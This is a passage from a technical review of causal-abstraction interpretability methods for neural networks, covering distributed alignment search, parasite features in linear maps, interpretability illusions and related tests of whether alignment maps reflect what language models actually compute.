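In the original DAS experiment, rotations scored at chance on small untrained networks, so their high scores on trained ones must be partly due to training. The reversible networks fail this check because they score from 80% to nearly 100% on untrained networks, which leaves little room for a trained network to score higher.

Subtracting the baseline would not fix the score. The trained 31M model would get a negative result only because its hidden states became harder for the map to separate.

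An untrained baseline also cannot detect a map that exploits information the network learned but does not use. In the four-input example, the network contains a copy of a that it does not use. If training put that copy there, an untrained network might lack it, and a high score on the trained network would look like evidence that the network uses a.

Control tasks address the problem from another direction. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted Hewitt and Liang's idea to interventions. They assembled 29 grammar tasks made of paired sentences. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". An intervention replaces the hidden state's component along one direction with the component from the other sentence. They measured its effect by how far it shifts the odds between the two words:

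```
effect = log [ p(base word) / p(source word)  before the swap
             × p(source word) / p(base word)  after the swap ]
```

An effect of zero means the swap did not change the odds. If the odds go from 9:1 in favour of "is" to 9:1 in favour of "are", the effect is log 81, or about 4.4 in natural logarithms.

For the control task, they replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones. In a gender task, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", so the search had to find a direction along which a swap makes the model prefer "give" to "dog". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. They compared DAS with several other ways of choosing the direction, including using the direction a linear probe learns.

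| Pythia model | DAS, effect / selectivity | Linear probe, effect / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 / 1.84 | 1.16 / 1.38 |
| 410M | 10.24 / 3.96 | 3.69 / 4.20 |
| 1B | 10.74 / 3.34 | 3.66 / 4.24 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 / 2.48 | 3.42 / 3.79 |

DAS has by far the largest effects, but in the larger models it is less selective than the probe. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because some of its swaps push the arbitrary words the wrong way. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its training, since no other method they tested uses the model's output to adjust its direction. DAS also found some effect in a newly initialised model.

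Each of these maps has a single direction, which is about as simple as a trained map can be, so the control is useful even when the map is linear. But it does not fully isolate the map's contribution, because the arbitrary words preserve the division into classes. If a model really does track gender, the search can more easily find a direction for "dog" and "give". Some of the effect that selectivity subtracts may therefore come from the network.

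Arora and colleagues did not test non-linear maps. A sufficiently flexible one would presumably do well on both sets of words, so selectivity would be near zero whether the hypothesis was true or false. The investigator would then know that the score is uninformative, but not which hypothesis to believe.

### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers had a similar dispute decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the two disputes, a link that Sutter, Minder and colleagues do not discuss. Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality* that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to rules. John Searle made a related argument soon afterwards.

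In a simple example, a rock is interpreted as an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's physical condition is slightly different every second, so an interpreter can label its conditions at odd seconds "A" and those at even seconds "B". The rock then goes through the automaton's states in the right order, but the interpreter's labeling supplies all the computation, as the map does in the four-input example.

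In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) replied that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. His account uses automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a system must divide into corresponding parts, and the causal relations among the parts must mirror the automaton's rules. A rock would have to be able to respond correctly even to changes that never happen, which Chalmers regards as a very strong constraint.

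Interchange interventions test for much the same thing. The theorem therefore yields a conclusion like Putnam's under conditions close to those Chalmers introduced to block it. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. The conclusion still follows because each coordinate of an unrestricted alignment map counts as a part, and a coordinate can depend on every neuron in the layer in any way.

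The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's claim because it concerns only algorithms for a task that the network already solves. It does not imply that a network that identifies grammatical errors implements a chess program. Shagrir argues that a less sweeping problem remains even without unusual maps, because Chalmers's theory and others like it still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

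### Accepting the match or restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard count a system as implementing an algorithm even if matching the two takes a contrived map. They illustrate a drawback of this view with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes two values. D1 records whether x1 and x2 match. D2, the circuit's output, is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects. No variable in the circuit records whether x3 and x4 match.

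But an investigator can define B2 as "D1 equals D2". If the first pair matches, the final answer is True exactly when the second pair matches. If the first pair differs, the answer is False exactly when the second pair matches. Either way, D1 equals D2 exactly when the second pair matches, so an invertible map turns the circuit into the graph with B1 and B2.

The poor fit between the graph and the circuit shows when the investigator intervenes, because changing one variable in the graph requires changing two in the circuit. To set B1 to "no match" and leave B2 alone, she has to set D1 to False and also make D2 depend only on whether x3 and x4 differ.

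Many people would say that this circuit does not really use the algorithm in the graph. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about explanation rather than implementation, because a contrived match gives control over a system without helping to predict what it will do on new inputs. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network. With this control, an investigator can change one variable while leaving the others as they were.

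In the four-input example, the investigator gets the predicted answer because the map calculates it and writes it into the number that the network reads. Anyone who can set a network's hidden state can control its output in this sense, whatever algorithm the network uses, so such control can be weak evidence for a particular algorithm.

The rival response is to restrict the maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Investigators can use linear maps if they have good reason to think that a feature is stored linearly, and otherwise have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues also note a circularity, since researchers want to use interventions to learn how networks store information, but restricting the map assumes part of the answer. Linearity is not a safe limit either, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues found spurious features with maps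 only slightly more expressive than rotations.

A theory of the subject matter could instead supply a restriction. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose using linguistic theory this way. They would allow only maps to subspaces that are consistent with known linguistic rules, and would add a measure of how localised a representation is.

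One of their examples is a Turkish sound rule that changes "n" to "ŋ" (the last sound in "sing") before "g" but not before "d". So *sen* + *ge* is pronounced *seŋge*, while *sen* + *de* stays *sende*. If a model has an internal feature for this rule, switching the feature off should produce *senge*, and switching it on in the wrong place should produce *seŋde*. The theory also identifies cases where the intervention should change nothing.

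These predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, so testing them is better than searching for any variable that happens to fit. But they mostly constrain the hypothesis rather than the map. A flexible map could be trained to produce *senge* and *seŋde* in the same way that the four-input map produces Yes and No. To rule that out, the theory would also have to limit how the map can combine neurons, and a rule about Turkish consonants does not obviously imply anything about the geometry of hidden states.

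## Testing a map on names and tasks it was not fitted to

A held-out test scores a map on data not used to fit it, which penalizes complexity indirectly. A map that has only memorised the swaps it was fitted to does no better than chance on new ones, while a map that captures a rule keeps its score, however many parameters it has.

The online code also uses held-out tests, and its total is the sum of their results. An ordinary held-out test is equivalent to only the last of these, so it does not measure how much data the map needed. A complex map may therefore receive no penalty in a held-out test if the investigator fits it to enough examples, and swaps are easy to generate.

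### New sentences, new names and new tasks

What a held-out test can detect depends on how its data differ from the data used for fitting. In indirect object identification, where the model had to work out that Kristi gave the mango to Juana, an investigator could test a map in three ways:

| What is new | Example | What a map could memorise and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The examples | Unseen sentences with familiar names | Facts about each name |
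| The vocabulary | Names that never appeared during fitting | Sentence patterns |
| The form of the task | A direct question about who received the mango | Anything the old and new forms share |

A probe that has memorised Hewitt and Liang's random word tags can still label new sentences, so testing it on new examples can reveal little. It would have to guess only for words missing from the training data.

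### Names the map had not seen

In their main experiment on this task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used no sentence in both the fitting data and the test data, but the same names could appear in both. With this split, the reversible network reached near-perfect IIA on untrained Pythia models.

They then repeated the test on the 410M model, with no names shared between fitting and testing. Even their complex maps no longer matched the algorithm to the untrained model. On the trained model, the reversible network still had perfect IIA, and a rotation had what they call reasonably high IIA.

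In the body of the paper, Sutter and colleagues write that the map fails to generalise to new names, but they don't mention there that it failed only on the untrained model. Elsewhere they write that their maps do generalise to unseen data, and that it would be interesting to study why. For untrained language models, this is true only of new sentences containing names used to fit the map.

A likely explanation is that an untrained model gives each name an essentially random vector, so what the map learns about "Kristi" doesn't help with a name it has never seen. A trained model may mark any repeated name the same way, and a map can use that mark for new names too. The researchers suggest only that the untrained model's score may depend critically on the overlap in names.

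The stricter split makes the untrained model useful as a baseline again. When the names overlapped, both models scored close to 1, so a high score could not be used to tell what training had added. With new names, the trained model's score must depend on something it learned. But the model might mark repeated names for some other purpose, and the reversible network could itself turn that mark into the algorithm's variable. The test also covered only one task and one layer of one size of model.

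### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used ordinary inputs to locate variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from 2024. They then changed the form of the task and tested whether those variables could predict which of the altered inputs the model would answer incorrectly.

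The model had five tasks: naming the person a sentence mentions only once, deciding whether a price falls within a range, giving a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. Each task also had two altered versions with the same rule for a correct answer. One altered version replaced dollar signs with lira signs, and another replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets.

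Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a causal graph for the task from earlier research, and use DAS to fit a linear map on inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new input, and record the part of its hidden state that the map assigns to the graph's variable.
3. Insert that part into the model's runs on several ordinary inputs that it answered correctly.
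4. Measure how often the model then gives the answer that the graph predicts. A higher share means that its answer to the new input is more likely to be right.

In the name task, the variable records whether the unrepeated name came first or second. If the unrepeated name came first in the new sentence, inserting the variable from that sentence into a run about Ann and Tom should make the model answer "Ann". If this works for nine ordinary sentences out of ten, the new input scores 0.9, and the investigator would expect the model to have answered it correctly.

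Huang and colleagues compared this score with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its own output) and with linear probes trained to predict directly whether an answer was right. Unlike counterfactual simulation, these probes need examples of wrong answers for training. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

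The table shows one altered version of each task. The probe column gives the better of two probes that do not use the graph's variables, and the other two columns each give the best version of their method.

| Change to the task | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in lira | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
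| City prompt in Japanese | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Misleading extra exam option | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 97%, 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten altered versions, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was smaller on the unaltered tasks, and for prices in dollars a probe scored higher than simulation (0.955 versus 0.907).

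In a further experiment with cities, simulation's advantage over confidence grew when the task was harder for the model. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. With Panamanian examples, the model's accuracy fell to 78%, and the AUC was 0.79 for confidence and 0.94 for simulation.

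The name and price results are less useful in practice than they look, because an investigator could compute the right answer from the causal graphs for those tasks and compare it with the model's. This wouldn't work for the exam questions, where the graph describes only how the model picks an option. Simulation's lead is also smaller on those questions.

Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features are the most robust predictors, but the results depend heavily on how those features are used. With Chinese names, the AUC was 0.611 when they measured how clearly the variable fell into one of its possible values, 0.806 when they trained a probe on it, and 0.997 when they used simulation, the only one of the three methods that passes the variable through the rest of the model. When they reworded the name task, a probe on the variable did worse (0.665) than a probe on parts of the hidden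 state outside it (0.749).

On unaltered tasks, IIA and AUC generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but poorly predicted the model's mistakes on altered inputs. The researchers think this is because the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest using AUC to choose between maps with similar IIAs.

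All the maps tested were linear, so the study does not show whether a more flexible map would predict mistakes less well. The maps also predict only whether the model's answer is right, not which wrong answer it will give.

### Why prediction might justify trust in a map

Geiger, Harding and Icard cite these results to support their view that a good explanation should help predict what a system does in new circumstances. They give three reasons: investigators see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, they often want to know what the system will do after further training, and most tasks have no exact boundary.

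Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, the same algorithm should work when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided she can tell the arrows apart.

The map matters because the new objects have to reach the right variable. If the map picks out quantities that the system relies on, the system should set them correctly for arrows as well as faces. A contrived map may not work for arrows, since it may combine quantities that happened to fit together only on the original inputs. This favours simple maps only to the extent that networks store information simply, and Geiger and colleagues expect that researchers will also have to deal with more complex storage.

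### Choosing the test

Researchers still have to decide which new circumstances count. In Sutter and colleagues' work, the score for the untrained model fell from near-perfect to failing when the fitting and test data no longer shared names. Huang and colleagues count a change as a shift if it leaves the mechanism for solving the task intact, so the hypothesis about that mechanism helps determine which tests are fair. They also deliberately chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. This gave them mistakes to predict, but the results may not carry over to changes the model handles well. Their test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, even for the longer Harry Potter passages, where the model fails only 4% of the time.

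An investigator can fit a map to the worst case within a set of possible conditions instead of choosing a few tests by hand. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) does this for pairs of causal models, one detailed and one coarse. Each variable depends on its causes and on outside noise, whose distribution is called the environment. A map τ from the detailed model to the coarse one is consistent if intervening on the detailed model and then applying τ gives the same distribution as applying τ first and then making the matching intervention on the coarse one.

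An exact abstraction has to be consistent in one fixed environment, and a uniform abstraction in every possible one. The second requirement is stronger, but learning such a map would take data from infinitely many environments. Felekis and colleagues require consistency across a chosen set, and look for the map that minimises:

```
max over environments within ε of the data
    [ average mismatch over interventions ]
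```

The distance ε is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Setting ε to zero gives the earlier methods, which assume that the environment never changes.

A simple made-up example shows what testing the worst case adds. Suppose the coarse model has one variable, the total of x1 and x2, and in the data x2 is always almost equal to x1. The maps x1 + x2 and 2 × x1 fit about equally well. If the noise changes so that x1 is 3 and x2 is 5, the first map gives the correct total of 8 and the second gives 6. A search over nearby environments can penalize the second map even if the data contain no such case.

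The researchers report that their method does better than existing ones when the environment shifts, and when the investigator has the wrong causal structure or matches interventions incorrectly. They give bounds to guide the choice of ε, but such bounds concern how far a sample is likely to be from its source and don't measure how unusual future inputs will be. Their maps are also linear and connect explicit causal models, so applying the method to a language model would require a suitable distance between sets of prompts, and it is not obvious which distance would place the names of Chinese poets near common American ones.

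### Maps that generalise without help from the network

A map can also pass a well-chosen test because it has learned to do the task itself. This may be how the reversible network that Sutter and colleagues used for hierarchical equality scored above 80% on an untrained network. That explanation is suggested by the task's objects, which are random numbers, so almost none of those in the test swaps were used to fit the map. Untrained networks also often scored above 80% on the related task with three pairs of objects.

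New objects are probably less of an obstacle here than new names, because two objects match if and only if their difference is zero. A map can learn this rule from a million examples and apply it to any other numbers in the same range. Held-out tests penalize memorization, which a map that has learned the rule doesn't need.

Spurious features can pass held-out tests even when the map is not very flexible. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features with linear maps.

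Comparing against an untrained model on the same held-out data can expose some of these maps. It did so for new names, where the untrained model failed. The high scores on untrained equality networks also show that a map can score well on a network that has not learned the task.

### What a failed test refutes

If the child fails with arrows, then Geiger, Harding and Icard would conclude that the original test had not measured the ability they had in mind. Whatever she uses to compare faces would represent sameness only within a limited domain, if at all. They could still hold that she used the algorithm on shapes and faces.

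A failure is harder to interpret in a network, because the investigator both proposed the algorithm and fitted the map. The map may have memorised the data it was fitted to, the network may store the variable differently for the new inputs, or it may not use the algorithm on them.

The network's own answers help separate these cases. If swaps fail mainly on inputs that the network also gets wrong, the hypothesis correctly identifies where the algorithm breaks down. This pattern produces a high AUC in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, so a failed swap can count in favour of the hypothesis. If swaps fail on inputs that the network answers correctly, either the map or the hypothesis is wrong for those inputs.

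The investigator can then fit another map of the same kind to some of the new inputs and test it on the rest. If the new map succeeds, the original map was probably at fault, and the algorithm may still be right. A second failure is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, but the network could be storing the variable in a form that this family of maps cannot capture. Trying a more expressive family would test that possibility, but the resulting map might do the task itself.

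## A carry digit found by a slightly richer linear map

Even a linear map can do part of a task itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained linear maps that seemed to locate the carry digit in a language model's addition, and others that made a noun's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They call what these maps find parasite features, which join two directions in the hidden state that the network itself does not connect. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. Swapping the feature's value between inputs then changes the output just as it would if the network used the hypothesised variable.

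### Reading and writing directions

Suppose an investigator swaps one coordinate of a linear alignment map. The map multiplies the hidden state h by an invertible matrix, so the coordinate's value is r · h, where r is the matrix's first row. After she replaces the base's value with the source's and applies the inverse map, the result is:

```
new state = base + [r · (source − base)] × w
```

Here w is the first column of the inverse matrix. The reading direction, r, determines which differences between the two inputs the swap picks up, and the writing direction, w, determines where in the hidden state it puts them. A matrix times its inverse is the identity, so r · w = 1.

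For a rotation, r and w are the same vector, with length 1, so a swap can change the state only along the direction it reads. Other invertible linear maps only have to satisfy r · w = 1, so w can be long and point in a very different direction from r.

An invented example with two numbers in the hidden state shows what this freedom allows. The first number is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the network ignores it when choosing a verb. The second number is −2 for every subject in the data. The network picks a singular verb if it is below −1 and a plural verb if it is above 1. The false hypothesis is that feminine subjects take plural verbs. With r = (1, 1/3) and w = (0, 3), r · w is 1, and the swaps come out like this:

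| Base | Source | Source − base | r · (source − base) | New state | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man (−1, −2) | woman (1, −2) | (2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 4) | plural |
| woman (1, −2) | man (−1, −2) | (−2, 0) | −2 | (1, −8) | singular |

In the first row, the two inputs differ only in gender, but the swap moves the steering number by 6. Both verbs match the false hypothesis's predictions. No rotation can produce this result. The best direction available to a rotation is at 45 degrees to both axes, which adds (1, 1) to the base and moves the steering number only from −2 to −1.

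If the investigator swapped both coordinates, the man's state would become the woman's, (1, −2), and the verb would stay singular. Swapping only the other coordinate changes the steering number by −6. The two effects cancel whenever the coordinates change together, as they do between ordinary inputs.

### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can match a network to an algorithm with one two-valued variable under three conditions:

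1. Some direction steers the output, so that a hidden state far enough along it in either sense produces the corresponding answer.
2. Some direction separates the inputs by the variable's value, with a gap between the two groups.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and each group is compact enough compared with the distances involved.

The third condition is needed because the map amplifies every difference along the separating direction, including differences within a group. Suppose the feminine subjects in the example range from 1 to 1.2 and the masculine ones from −1.2 to −1. The map must multiply a difference of 2 by more than 1.5 to carry the steering number from −2 past 1. It must also multiply a difference of 0.2 by less than 5, so that a swap between two masculine subjects doesn't push the number above −1. The factor of 3 used above meets both requirements, but no factor would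 if each group were spread over a full unit.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answer when the base and source have the same value. A network that adds correctly meets this condition, but one that ignores gender does not, because the algorithm makes verbs plural after feminine subjects and the network doesn't. In the gender experiment, the researchers therefore required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender change nothing.

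A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot amplify distances, so the groups themselves must lie far apart. In the example, each group would have to be more than 3 units from the midpoint instead of 1. The groups must also be compact along both directions. Restricting maps to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but does not exclude them.

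Whether a feature is parasitic depends on whether its two directions are causally unrelated, a term Sutter and colleagues define only informally. They offer two signs, either of which should normally be sufficient. The directions may concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or moving along the separating direction may leave the steering boundary unchanged.

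### Gender made to control a verb

The first experiment used Pythia-1B, which matches verbs to their subjects competently. "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both take "is", but the tested hypothesis was that the second takes "are". No competent English model should work this way, so a sound test should reject the hypothesis.

Their map rotates the whole hidden state and then applies an invertible 2×2 matrix to two of the rotated coordinates. They swapped one of those two coordinates at the subject noun. Fitting the map on 400 pairs of sentences took about two minutes per layer, and the swap then had strong effects on 50 held-out pairs. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

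They repeated the test on two other models, using the log-odds measure from the grammar tasks of Arora and colleagues. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.03 with a rotation and 2.83 with the richer map, so swaps multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 8 and 17. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.53 and 2.46, so the rotation did at least as well. The researchers leave open whether rotations find parasite features in that model. They probably do, since GPT-2 Medium presumably does not choose verbs by gender either.

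### The carry in two-digit addition

The second experiment tests a hypothesis that researchers had seriously proposed, unlike the agreement hypothesis, which is too strange to mislead anyone. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for interpretability methods, suggests that a model may add the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and use a carry variable to record whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from 2024, solves over 99% of these addition problems, but earlier attempts to find the carry variable in it with rotations had failed.

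A typical swap uses "The sum of 27 and 64 is" as the base and "The sum of 18 and 11 is" as the source. Only the base needs a carry, so replacing its carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers fitted the richer map to 34,400 pairs at the last position in the prompt and tested it on 1,000 others. It succeeded where rotations had failed, and it worked best at layer 20. An investigator could reasonably have concluded that Llama stores the carry in a form slightly too complicated for a rotation to capture.

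The researchers then looked at where the prompts lie in the plane of the map's two special coordinates. They moved the hidden states of randomly chosen test prompts to points across this plane and recorded how the answers changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. To raise or lower the answer by 10, they had to move a prompt along the other diagonal, away from both groups. The plane for gender and verb number had the same layout.

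For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map to ordinary subject–verb agreement. Prompts with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and prompts with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural ones, so moving a prompt to where the other group lies changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the separating and steering directions are perpendicular in the parasitic planes. The position of the prompts is better evidence than this angle, because a linear map can change the angle but cannot move the prompts into a different output region.

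They also removed the plane from layer 20 altogether, an operation called ablation, and let Llama finish its calculation:

| Plane removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Random planes, ten trials | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

If the ones digits are random, 45% of problems need a carry, so losing the carry information should cause far more errors than this. The plane is enough to control the answer, but Llama can add almost as well without it. The researchers caution that later parts of a language model can sometimes compensate for a removed part, so a small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the plane. They could not run this check on gender and verb number because there was no baseline accuracy to reduce.

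A further test kept the carry as the separating variable but trained the map to change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version scored at least 96.6%. A carry would not change a sum by, say, 7, so these maps must be parasitic. The high score of the map for 10 is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis, though this does not prove that map is parasitic too. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps non-linearly.

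### The carry map under the four charges

By the simplest count, the richer map adds only the four entries of a 2×2 matrix. If each parameter adds half of log2 n bits, where n is the 34,400 swaps used for fitting, each entry adds 7.5 bits and all four add about 30. If half the swaps should change the sum, guessing which ones would take about 34,400 bits. Description length and Bayesian evidence would therefore both favour the richer map.

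The penalty is much larger if the investigator counts the numbers that determine the swap. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so with a rotation, where r and w are the same vector of length 1, there are 4,095 free parameters. With the richer map, r and w can differ, and together they have 8,190. Rotating the state and adjusting two coordinates allows every single-coordinate swap that any invertible linear map allows, because any two vectors lie in a common plane. At 7.5 bits each, 8,190 parameters add about 61,700 bits, which is more bits than guessing takes.

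This heavier penalty would prevent the mistake only until there were enough swaps. Two-digit numbers give 8,100 addition problems and over 65 million ordered pairs of problems. With a million swaps, the parameters would add about 82,000 bits, but guessing would take a million bits. The penalty would also count against a rotation that had found a real variable, because it depends on the map's form and not on whether the network uses what the map finds.

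If complexity is measured by the matrix entries, the richer map would be slightly more complex than the rotation and much more accurate. An investigator could easily read the resulting steep rise in the accuracy-complexity curve as a sign that she had reached the right family of maps.

The map also passed its held-out test, and a stricter test might not have helped. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues made a review's topic control its sentiment, so that replacing an entertainment noun with a food noun favoured "negative" even when the adjectives were positive. The test sentences used only nouns and adjectives absent from the fitting data, and swaps between topics still made the predicted label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map generalises because both of its directions exist in the network and behave consistently on new inputs, even though the link between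 them is false.

### An earlier dispute about illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar problem with single directions, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected, because the output never depends on it. The second is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

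Suppose the base input is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping the third number gives the output 5, as expected. But swapping along the direction halfway between the first two numbers turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), which also gives 5. This swap reads the difference between source and base from the disconnected number and writes part of it into the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be a real case in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification. A swap along a direction that DAS had learned in one block of neurons reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole block increased it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores. A swap along the remainder reduced the preference by only 13.5%, so most of the original effect depended on the part they had removed.

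Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test also rejects good explanations. They applied it to the third number in the copying network, which does carry the input. After they removed the part that has no effect through the output weights, swapping its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained.

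The 20% figure arises because Wu and colleagues did not rescale the shortened direction to length 1. Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks better than the genuine one. Rescaling would let both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the test fails to single out the illusory direction in the example designed to illustrate it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels for the copying network are artificial, since rotating its hidden state swaps the directions' roles. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

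Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect matters because several components often contribute to one answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably would not work for other facts. If someone did find a solid example, Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of hidden causal structure, not as an illusion. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

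The objections to the evidence do not apply to the carry map, which worked on almost every swap and on new problems. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features, where the network may use the separating direction for something else and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs.

### States that ordinary inputs do not produce

Another way to look for false matches is to check whether a swap produces a hidden state that the network would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often do this. They call the divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't.

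In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is inactive for every ordinary input. When they add the average difference between the classes to a state from class B, the network switches to class A, but in one of two cases it does so only because the third unit becomes active. The output then matches the hypothesis, but it comes from a pathway the network doesn't use in normal operation. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such a change is harmful depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer. They give no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

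Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built test cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off shows which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", distance from the nearest natural state identified these interventions with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because they tended to be closer to natural states than the other interventions.

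Their own test restricts later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Parasite features may often be this harder kind, because a swap can produce a state that the network does reach, but from different inputs. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on out-of-range neurons, but this is weak evidence that parasite features are rare.

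Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole hidden state at the same place, since swapping the whole state requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction, as with the steering number's opposing shifts of 6 and −6 in the man and woman example.

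Such excesses are common even with rotations. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction that DAS learned at the last hidden state moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. DAS normally rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

The comparison is an imperfect test for false matches. It flags the disputed GPT-2 direction (46.7% against −8% for the whole block), but it also flags a direction elsewhere in the model that Makelov and colleagues validated as faithful (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction belongs to the variable. The comparison should work well for gender and verb number, since replacing the whole state at "man" with the state at "woman" should leave the verb singular.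 It is less useful for the carry, because a whole-state swap at the end of the prompt can bring in the source's digits along with its carry.

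## Counting the bits in a whole explanation

Researchers could use the carry map to change Llama's sums by 10, but the map did not explain how Llama adds. An alignment map covers one or two variables and leaves the rest of the network unexplained, so a penalty on the map's complexity does not count most of what a full explanation would need. Researchers can instead start from a behaviour of the whole network, such as always giving the right answer, and ask how much they have to state before that behaviour stops being surprising.

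The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on mathematical methods for AI alignment, calls this surprise accounting. Jacob Hilton describes it in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024):

```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation
               + surprise of the behaviour, given the explanation
```

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could easily have been different. The second is −log2 of the probability that the behaviour would arise by chance, given those facts. Both terms are in bits, so their sum resembles the two-part code for probes. Hilton compares the sum to the Bayesian information criterion, a rough approximation to the Bayesian evidence.

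### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs. The top half combines them in a tree of seven gates, each an AND or an OR, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half is another tree of seven gates on the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

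With no explanation, each output could equally well have been TRUE or FALSE, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise. Hilton then adds facts about the circuit one at a time:

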